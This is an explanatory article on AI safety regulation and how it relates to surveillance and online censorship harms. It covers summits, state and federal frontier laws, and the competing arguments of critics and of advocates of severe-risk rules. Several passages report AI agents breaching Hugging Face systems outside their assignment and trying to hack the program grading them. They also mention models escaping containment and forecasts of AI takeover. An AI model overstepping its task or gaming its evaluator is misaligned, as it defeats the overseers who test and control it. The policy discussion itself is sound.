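# AI safety regulation and the existing harms of surveillance and online censorship

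## What AI safety regulation and existing technology harms are

AI safety regulation consists of the rules and public bodies that governments present as preventing dangerous behaviour by artificial intelligence or misuse of it. Nearly all of it dates from after 2022. Much older laws govern what companies and states may do with people's data and speech, and critics with quite different politics agree that these laws have often worked badly. They disagree with AI policymakers about whether the new rules cover mass surveillance, misuse of personal data and the suppression of lawful speech online, whether governments should have dealt with these existing harms first, and whether officials who handled them badly should now get power over AI.

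The debate contrasts documented harms with catastrophic risks. A documented harm has already happened to identifiable people and is recorded in a court ruling, regulator's decision, official inquiry or careful study. In January 2020, for instance, Detroit police arrested a man for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his old licence photograph to a shop's camera footage. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage, though the exact threshold varies by law. One example is an epidemic that someone designs with an AI model's help. This has not happened, and supporters of rules against it want to keep it from happening.

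### Two meanings of "safety"

The word "safety" had two meanings in American AI policy before any legislature had passed a law on the most capable models. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The Blueprint treated safety as independent audits, limits on the use of data and protection from discrimination, while SB 1047 was mainly about stopping certain models from causing mass casualties or huge financial losses. Wang points out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

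AI safety regulation is "narrow" when it addresses only catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is "broad" when it also addresses rights and everyday harms. Legislators usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the European Union's heaviest duties begin at 10^25.

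The international history starts with the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a statement that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories named human rights, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that governments must address, and called all of them "critically important". But they set a working agenda only for frontier risk, which was to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and national policies to match. They left the everyday harms to "existing fora", whose efforts they welcomed, and much of the later argument is about whether those forums were adequately addressing the harms.

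American policy at the time was broader. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that covered AI in housing, work and education as well as frontier models. Vice President Harris, in London for the summit, called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk". *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) interprets this phrase as an attempt to unite two rival camps. Harris also asked, rhetorically, whether it is existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

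Both countries moved away from the broad meaning. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave it a remit running from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025, the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, the technology secretary told Parliament that the new name only reflected the priorities the staff had always had. That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, though his launch speech may not accurately reflect what the institute's scientists then worked on.

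In the same statement to both houses, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) assigned the dropped subjects to other parts of the department. For bias, he named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of technical and social remedies, and for the wider economy, a programme on AI assurance. Neither is a regulator, and he named nothing specific for freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was among the specialists who objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

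In June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It was instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The AI summits also dropped "safety" from their names. Paris held an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

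### The frontier laws of 2025 and 2026

Legislators began to pass AI safety laws as the term was going out of fashion. Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and brought it into line with California's law through an amendment signed the following March. The act applies from 1 January 2027, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that in many places it copies the Californian text outright. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a version that Dougherty (2026), reporting from the signing, described as the first in the country to require yearly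 independent audits.

All three laws are narrow. They require large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. In California, according to MultiState (2025), an incident must injure 50 or more people or do $1 billion in damage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine sets of rules and promises up to June 2026 and found that nearly all call for a published safety plan and a risk assessment, but that they differ on which risks to cover. American state bills cover weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over the model itself. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and its code of practice add large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which makes the European regime the main working example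 of broad regulation.

The US federal government has moved more slowly and less steadily. The Trump administration opposed state AI laws from the start, and in December 2025 it ordered a task force to challenge them in court. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House considered requiring government review before release but settled on a voluntary scheme in June, according to CSIS. That month it also used export controls, which were not designed for this purpose, to cut off non-US citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model.

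By mid-September three federal texts were in circulation:

- The draft Great American AI Act, whose frontier provisions closely track the state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* showed.
- The FRONTIER Act, which two Republican congressmen introduced on 23 July with a Democrat among the first cosponsors. It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
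- A Senate draft that goes further than either. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop a release.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, so a federal law with narrow requirements could still override state laws that have nothing to do with frontier models.

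### Surveillance

Surveillance here means the systematic collection or analysis of information about people, whether or not it involves AI. States intercept communications, run camera networks with facial recognition, and keep databases of travel, phone and financial records. Companies log people's movements through their phones, track them across websites and apps to sell advertising, and monitor staff at work.

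State and commercial surveillance overlap in practice. Police can demand a company's records with a warrant, and government agencies can buy location data from brokers, who collected it for commercial reasons. A rule that binds only companies, or only the state, therefore leaves a loophole. AI changes the cost of surveillance more than the principle, because software can now transcribe and search a million recordings that analysts once had to listen to.

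### Three things called censorship

People use "censorship" for three different acts, and the remedies for them have little in common.

Online speech can be restricted by legal order, official pressure or a platform's own moderation. A legal order is the most straightforward. A court or authorised agency, acting under a published law, requires a service to delete a post, close an account or block a site. The target can usually see the order and appeal. Official pressure, which lawyers call jawboning, occurs when an official tries to get speech removed by threat or persuasion, without an order. It is harder to contest because the company makes the final decision and the speaker may never learn that an official was involved. In its own moderation, a platform removes or demotes lawful posts under its own rules, for reasons that may be commercial, ethical or political.

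Some cases fall between these. A law may punish a service for leaving illegal material up but not for deleting too much. A cautious company will then delete some lawful posts too, which is called over-removal. The law causes these deletions even though no official orders any particular one.

The word "censorship" is disputed partly because it is an accusation. In American constitutional law, the First Amendment restrains government and leaves private companies free to choose what they carry, so on a strict view a platform cannot censor. That distinction may matter little to someone who has lost an account on a service that most of the country uses. Laws also differ between countries. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but lawful in the United States, so deleting a post that does so enforces the criminal code in Germany and suppresses lawful speech in the United States. Politicians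 also stretch the term. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the remaking of the American AI institute, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example, and the institute's work had consisted largely of research, testing and voluntary guidance.

Below, "platform censorship" means the suppression of lawful speech on online services. The cause is identified each time as law, official pressure or the company's own choice.

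### Who regulates what

No single regulator is responsible for all of this, even within one country. Data protection authorities, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission or Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, enforce the rules on handling personal data. Under the European Union's general data protection law, they can order a company to stop using data and fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The United States has no general federal data protection authority. Its closest equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency that can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including when a company breaks its own privacy promises.

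Online safety regulators, a newer group, oversee speech on platforms. The regulator is Ofcom in Britain and the eSafety Commissioner in Australia, while the European Commission supervises the largest services in the EU. The United States again has no federal counterpart, and the First Amendment would make one difficult to create.

Intelligence agencies are mostly outside the reach of all these bodies, because data and AI laws commonly contain a national security exemption, which excludes military and intelligence uses. That leaves specialised overseers and the courts to oversee them. Courts also hear appeals against the other bodies' decisions, and claims that officials pressured platforms usually end up in court.

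AI safety institutes test models and publish research. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, and by mid-2026 it had them with five, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It cannot fine a company or hear a complaint from a member of the public. State officials in America and the European AI Office in Brussels enforce the frontier laws. Under the present division of labour, a person whose face a company has scraped from the web, or whose lawful post has vanished, is not supposed to approach an AI safety institute and would have no reason to.

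### Three claims that run together

Arguments that AI safety regulation ignores existing harms usually contain up to three separate claims, and a speaker can switch between them without noticing.

The coverage claim is that AI safety rules do not deal with existing harms. A law covers a harm if its operative provisions, the parts that require or forbid something, address that harm. A mention in the preamble does not count. Anyone can check this claim by reading the statutes. Coverage is separate from enforcement, which consists of investigations, orders, penalties and remedies, because a law may forbid a practice for years without anyone being fined for it.

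The priority claim is that governments should deal with existing harms before future ones. Reading statutes will not settle whether they should, because that depends on how likely and how large the future harms are, whether work on one kind of harm takes money or attention from work on the other, and how to weigh definite harm to some people against uncertain harm to very many.

The competence claim is that regulators who mishandled speech and privacy should not be trusted with AI. The evidence is their records, which show two opposite kinds of failure. A regulator can overreach by pushing services to remove lawful speech, or neglect its work by leaving complaints about data unanswered for years. Overreach is a reason to give regulators less power, but a regulator that neglects its work may need more staff.

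Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. If AI safety rules don't cover existing harms, that doesn't mean regulators have the wrong priorities, as long as other laws address those harms. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants strict limits on superintelligent AI, took roughly this position before a Canadian parliamentary committee. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that he did not believe "it should be one or the other", and that existing legislation and liability should take care of current harms. Miotti can accept the coverage claim and still reject the priority claim. European rules, by contrast, do cover violations of rights, but a critic might still think the AI Office should pursue those before bioweapons.

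The competence claim is that regulators cannot be trusted with speech and data. If that is true, it counts against giving them new powers over frontier AI, but it counts just as much against giving them a bigger programme on surveillance and platforms. Withholding power from the state also does not make that power disappear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and anyone who relies on the competence claim needs to answer that question.

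### Three positions

The documented-harms position is that governments should first address the harm technology is already doing to identifiable people, and should be wary of calling that work "AI safety." Chen, who directs policy at the research institute Data & Society, fears that under that label activists will be left administering audits and risk assessments while no one challenges the data extraction that makes AI profitable.

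The severe-risk position is that the most capable models could do damage too large for the law to repair afterwards, so they need their own rules beforehand. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, holds this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as reasons to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for legislation.

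The restraint position is that regulators should not get broad new powers over AI, because officials will eventually use powers granted for safety against speech and ordinary business. Lutnick's complaint is a version of this position from within government, and people who distrust the administration he serves in can hold it for the same reason.

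## The view that documented harms should come first

People who think governments should address documented harms first disagree on whether the other risks are real. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, think they are not. In their 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they call human extinction an "imagined" threat. The essay opens with wrongful arrests, a growing "surveillance dragnet", defamation and deepfake pornography. It also lists discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

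Twelve participants in the Bletchley summit took a milder position in a joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *Civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation to address well established harms*. They asked governments to deal with "the full range of risks" and argued that laws and institutions built for today's problems are the groundwork for handling later ones. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks. Proof that the future risks are real would refute Bender and Hanna's version of the position but not the signatories'.

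### The argument from evidence

1. Harms that have happened leave records that outsiders can check.
2. Predictions of catastrophe rest largely on research that outsiders cannot check.
3. Governments should act first where the evidence is best.
4. So they should act first on harms that have happened.

The summit signatories support the first premise with "a decade's worth of evidence" on discrimination, security and privacy lapses, competition problems and bad information. Bender and Hanna focus on the second. They argue that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or from academics with heavy industry funding. They call many of these publications "junk science" because nobody can reproduce the results, trade secrecy hides the methods, and the tests do not measure what they are supposed to. One of their examples is OpenAI's claim that GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, could solve problems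 absent from its training data, which nobody could check because OpenAI would not show anyone the data.

That was a fair complaint. The third premise is the weak one. A court ruling can establish that a harm happened without establishing how common it is or which rule would stop it. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no record before it happens, so a government that always waited for the best evidence would never prepare for one.

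### The argument from responsibility

1. How officials describe a risk affects whom they expect to fix it.
2. If they describe it as a property of a model, they will look to engineers and technical measures.
3. Much of the harm depends on what institutions decide, such as where to use a system and how far to trust its output.
4. So rules about models let those institutions off too lightly.

A more accurate face matcher might have prevented the Detroit arrest, but so might a police rule against arresting anyone based on a match.

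The legal researcher Jenny Domino and the technology researcher Jen Weedon develop this argument in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026). They maintain that AI risk only looks like an objective property of models, because people have already chosen "what to name, measure, and address". Their examples are the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and a breach of the AI hosting company Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing, both in summer 2026. In both cases, they conclude, public discussion defined the risk by what the models could do and gave much less attention to the choices of the people who designed the tests, weak governance, or the consequences for users. Domino and Weedon see the same tendency in words like "mitigations" and "safeguards", which describe a company reducing its risks and leave out the rights of the people affected.

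*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, supports the practical side of the argument. It argues that technical risk management suits large developers and their experts but does not reduce harm enough, and that governments should also intervene in organisations' procedures and in professional training.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, made a simpler version of this argument in a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) excerpted on the social network Mastodon. She asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, and she thinks they should ask the same about a model that has supposedly gone rogue. But Gebru also mentioned the permits that bridge builders need. Builders must meet this requirement before the bridge can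 hurt anyone, and people worried about severe risks want the same kind of rule for frontier models. Her analogy therefore supports holding companies responsible but gives little support to waiting until harm is documented.

### The argument from remedy

1. A person whom a company or government has wrongly harmed has a claim to a remedy, such as a correction, compensation or an end to the practice.
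2. The claim rests on what has already happened, so no forecast about AI can weaken it.
3. Many people with such claims cannot get a remedy at present.
4. So governments should provide remedies now, whatever they believe about future AI.

Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, wrote about the third premise in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, just after the Bletchley summit. He described people whose welfare payments, credit scores or police reports depend on automated decisions, and who have little power to find out what is happening or to challenge it. He thought these harms "don't demand innovation", only closer adherence to existing human rights. The summit signatories likewise wanted governments to begin with "real enforcement of existing laws" and to add means of redress, legal liability and powers to impose sanctions where these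 were missing.

A British parliamentary committee has since questioned how well existing laws can deal with AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists problems with existing protections, including uncertain liability, the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm, and the lack of an effective remedy. A claimant may not know whether to blame the developer, the supplier or the public body that used the system. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for new legislation and a single AI regulator that could enforce it.

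This argument is the hardest of the four to rebut, because it holds even if every warning about frontier models is correct. But it shows only that governments should provide remedies now, not that they should provide them first. AI safety institutes would do little of that work, so a government can fund both remedies and safety testing unless they compete for the same money, staff or legislative time.

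### The argument from corporate gain

1. Enforceable duties cost companies money and expose them to penalties.
2. Companies can use work that they present as safety or privacy protection to escape such duties, or to persuade governments to settle for weaker ones.
3. They have the money and expertise to do this.
4. So governments should enforce duties over existing harms first, and should not accept companies' own safety work as a substitute.

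On the third premise, Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies spent in a year lobbying the EU with the approximately €2 million that a leading fund spent on advocacy for rights and democracy in AI. The comparison is rough because it sets a whole industry's lobbying on all subjects against one fund's grants.

Yew and Judge (2025) explain the second premise in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, using the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid a law and activity that changes the law. They argue that privacy technologies can help companies avoid existing laws, while safety evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, help companies shape future laws.

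The route around existing law runs through its definitions. Data protection law generally applies when someone collects or processes personal data. A company can therefore try to escape it by arguing that the data is not personal, or that the company never collected or processed it. Yew and Judge describe how three technologies support such arguments:

- Encryption scrambles data, and a company can argue that scrambled data no longer identifies anyone. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to match online advertising with purchases in shops, using a technique that finds overlaps between two encrypted datasets. Google argued that neither side could see the other's identifiable information. It could still find out whether its advertisements had led to sales.
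- Federated learning trains a model on people's own devices and sends back only the resulting adjustments to the model. The company can then argue that it never collected the underlying data. In 2021 Google told EU legislators that techniques like this would make it hard to show compliance with the dataset rules in the draft AI Act.
- Synthetic data is artificial data that a computer generates, often with another AI model. A company can argue that nobody collected it and that it describes no identifiable person, so the company needs no one's consent to use it.

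These are arguments that companies can make, and a court may reject them.

Safety evaluations can influence legislators who are still deciding what to require, though they do not exempt a company from any existing law. A developer promises to add protections if tests show that a model has become dangerously capable, and it presents the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. When a legislature proposes binding rules, the developer may object that the science of testing is too young. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, in which he called the "nascency" of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. The government then prioritizes developing the science, and the voluntary promises stay in place.

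Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies protect no one, and they do not measure how much regulation companies have avoided. In their clearest example of a company getting what it wanted, Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software, whose code anyone can use and alter, from the AI Act. The final Act exempts much of it. But other groups may have wanted the same exemption, so this does not prove that Google caused it.

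The state frontier laws have weakened the argument somewhat by making safety plans mandatory, although developers still write the plans. The audits in Illinois partly meet the summit signatories' demand that companies should not "mark their own homework".

The draft Great American AI Act could do more damage. It combines duties for frontier developers with limits on state AI laws, as Novak (2026) reported in *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. If it passed, companies might accept narrow federal duties and escape state rules on other harms. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru more broadly accused executives of exaggerating their systems' powers and lobbying for "self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

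Amodei's letter does not support this accusation well, because SB 1047 was a safety bill and he was arguing against parts of it. Companies resist binding safety duties too. The argument is therefore strong against voluntary safety schemes and weak safety laws that override stronger rules, but it is not a reason for governments to avoid binding safety rules in general.

### Harms that leave no record

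Someone who shares the concern for people already harmed can still object to prioritizing "documented" harms. If governments rank harms by how well they are recorded, much surveillance and censorship will rank low because it is hidden. Unlike an arrest, a secret purchase of location data may leave no record that the public can see, and a person may never notice that a platform has quietly demoted their post. Domino and Weedon's point about choosing what to measure also applies to choosing which harms to investigate.

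Companies and agencies also hold many of the relevant records, so a strict demand for proof benefits those that withhold them. Yew and Judge cite work by Stephen Casper and colleagues on how calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can delay regulation, much as the tobacco industry and opponents of climate policy did by disputing the science. The summit signatories admitted that they spoke for "a limited few" because few civil society groups had received invitations, and they asked for more voices from outside the richer countries.

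The best reply is that governments should improve the record of harms. The signatories called for compulsory transparency and testing, with independent evaluators entitled to the data they need. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender urged regulators to hear from those "actually experiencing the harms", such as workers whose bosses have replaced them and people living near data centres.

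This reply is convincing, but it changes the position. If a government demands records because it suspects hidden harm, it is acting before anyone has documented that harm. Supporters of the position can therefore no longer say that governments should wait for proof, though they can still distinguish a harm that is happening out of sight from one that has never happened.

### The growth of AI capabilities since 2023

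In 2023 Bender and Hanna wrote that large language models had no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. That claim looks much weaker now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, in November 2026. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported the mathematician Levent Alpöge's announcement that Anthropic models had proved a generalised version, with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. His title jokes about the term "stochastic parrots", which Bender, Gebru and their co-authors introduced in 2021 for models that recombine text without understanding it.

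Nobody had found a proof before, so no model could have copied this one from its training data. That removes the old doubt about whether models can solve new problems, but it does not show that they will cause a catastrophe.

Bender and her co-authors have kept their position as AI capabilities have grown. Bender's *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (January 2026) rejects the suggestion that critics of AI are afraid, badly informed or thinking wishfully. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, September 2026) repeats a judgement from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that the evidence for the doomsday scenarios is "thin" or "even nonexistent", and recommends an article disputing that OpenAI's models had "escaped containment". Their case against the severe-risk position still relies heavily on doubting what AI can do, so each new demonstration of AI's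 abilities could weaken it.

Other critics' arguments do not depend on doubts about AI's capabilities. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is a problem "not because it misdescribes AI" but because it helps the industry concentrate power, spread its products quickly and keep the public out of decisions. More capable models would not weaken this argument and might strengthen it.

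The left-wing press has split over the question. On 16 September 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin published Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, which dismisses talk of extinction as a way to attract investment. The next day it ran Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, which calls for organised labour and state regulation to confront dangers that Phillips considers real. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, had already told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. A supporter of the summit statement could agree with Phillips and Futrelle, and would still want the man wrongly arrested in Detroit to get his remedy without waiting for a frontier law.

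## The view that severe future risks need rules of their own

Supporters of frontier laws can agree that the man in Detroit should get his remedy now. Courts can compensate someone for a wrongful arrest, but they could do little after an engineered epidemic, so these supporters want rules that apply before the harm. They can hold this view without thinking that surveillance or censorship matters less. To defend it, they have to show that existing laws would not prevent a catastrophe, which is fairly easy, and that a new law could, which is harder.

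### The evidence behind the 2026 proposals

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked systems unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the program grading them.

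Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that more capable models might behave in the same way. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period starts in March 2027, so it is too early to check his estimate.

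The evidence for faster progress has grown since he wrote. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

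Amodei wants "pacing" rather than a pause, meaning that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word more strictly, to mean controlling when anyone in a country, or in the world, develops AI above a set level of capability.

Amodei also runs Anthropic, which sells frontier models. Karpf agreed with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is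 a good objection to voluntary schemes, and it strengthens the case for a binding law.

People without Amodei's commercial interest have made related demands. In September, more than 100 AI experts signed a letter asking for more independent oversight of the leading companies, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs at the world's top AI companies*. In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They asked developers to start by keeping models capable of cyberattacks off the internet. They also wanted an international body to set standards for containing models. Companies would have to report failures to that body, and the reports would eventually become public.

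Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories came from 34 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. If he is right, there is less reason to slow AI down, but a rule requiring proper containment would still have been useful.

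### Losses that nobody can undo

If a government waits for a documented AI-assisted epidemic before making rules, the rules will come too late to prevent the first one. Liability works badly here because no company could pay for the damage, and compensation would not help the people who died. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published earlier in 2026, Amodei added that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

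This argument supports some frontier rules better than others. People might be able to repair their computers and start again after a botnet did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but an epidemic or a lasting loss of control over AI would not allow that kind of recovery. The botnet, Amodei's main example in September, is therefore a poor illustration of a loss that nobody can undo, though the loss would still be very large.

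Existing harms can also be permanent, so permanence does not set future risks apart either. People cannot change their faces after a company leaks their face scans, and a wrongly convicted person never gets back the years spent in prison. Supporters of frontier rules therefore have to rely on scale as well, meaning the number of people who might die and the chance that no working institutions would be left to help the survivors. The argument from permanence does not settle how likely a catastrophe must be to justify the cost of preventing it.

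### The time it takes to make rules

Amodei compared legislatures to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because Congress can take several years to pass a law. In the four years before he wrote, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. If legislators wait until a danger is obvious, the models that pose it may be in use before a law passes.

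But a law written too early may target the wrong danger. Amodei accepts this, and says Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy has had the same problem. When a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, he wrote, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense", because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

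His answer is to legislate in stages. Companies would first have to disclose their safety tests and report incidents, and legislators would use what they learned to write binding rules. Anthropic supported the state transparency laws on this basis. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the second stage was due, and proposed a system like the one for aircraft:

- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
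- The government could block or deter a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents involving the four risks.

In November, Amodei extended the plan to cover development as well as release, with evaluators working inside companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Legislating in stages is a reasonable way to avoid bad rules, but it gives up part of the time gained by starting early. Binding rules come only once the danger is visible, and Amodei himself estimates that policy was already at least a year behind at that point. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for things that take years to build and will be useful whatever the danger turns out to be, such as expert staff, testing methods and a legal duty to report incidents.

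### A gap in the law

Before 2025, no American state or federal law specifically required a developer to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, whereas a person with a complaint about data or speech could at least look for a statute and a regulator. Hacking and terrorism were crimes, but criminal law mostly deals with the attacker, often after the attack. Supporters of frontier rules conclude that new legislation should fill this gap.

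Frontier rules in three American states and the European Union have since narrowed this gap. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The scientists behind the October letter evidently disagree. In the United States, the main remaining gap is the power to stop a dangerous release.

The main objection to this division of labour is that a statute does not guarantee protection. Surveillance has had statutes and overseers for decades, yet a large loophole still lets American agencies buy people's data from brokers. Amodei himself wants it closed, and wrote that it "predates AI", though AI makes such data far more revealing.

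Supporters reply that legislators should fix a weak surveillance law by amending it. A laboratory that tests models for biological risks has no power over what data the police buy, and adding privacy to its duties would not give it any. That is a sound reason to design the laws separately, but it assumes that legislators will both regulate AI and amend surveillance law, and they left the data-broker gap open long before frontier AI took up any of their time. A critic can accept separate laws and still ask why legislators have taken so long to fix the one on surveillance.

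### Why supporters want narrow laws

Supporters also think a narrow law is easier to pass and harder to abuse. The evidence that narrow laws are easier to pass is mixed. SB 1047 and SB 53 were both narrow, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. SB 53's requirements were lighter, which may have mattered more than its scope. The European Union, by contrast, passed a broad law.

The claim about abuse is more convincing. Amodei would limit the blocking power to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An official who disliked a model's answers about an election would have no lawful reason to block it, whereas a vaguer power over "harmful" models might provide one. But officials could still use other laws to restrict models. The US government relied on export controls when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

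### The view that the two concerns help each other

Some people reject the idea that one must choose between addressing existing harms and future ones. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 essay by a writer in the safety camp, argued that the ethics and safety camps both wanted compulsory evaluations, standards and more democratic control. Both had supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, and both faced opposition from industry. According to research the essay cited, industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023.

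The essay also complicates the argument that companies use safety work to avoid rules on existing harms, because a company can also use concern about existing harms to put off rules on future risks. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, had urged people to focus on "current problems" with AI and leave "speculative future risks" aside. The writer doubted that Meta cared much about current problems either.

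The alliance has since become more visible. Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligent AI, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the consumer group Public Citizen, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

Liability is another shared cause. In his November essay, Amodei opposed letting companies escape lawsuits merely by complying with an AI law, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The same liability rules could help a person defamed by a chatbot and a hospital hacked by an AI agent. Audits are harder to share, because a test for bioweapons knowledge will not find discrimination in hiring.

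The two camps' interests can also diverge when legislators bargain. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, leaving states free to go further "in most areas". Mowshowitz would not let Congress override state rules on frontier AI, except perhaps very narrowly, but is open to it overriding state rules on deepfakes, content labels and child safety. Under that trade, people who put documented harms first would lose the laws they care about. The two camps can help each other only as long as neither trades away the other's protections.

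### AI as a normal technology

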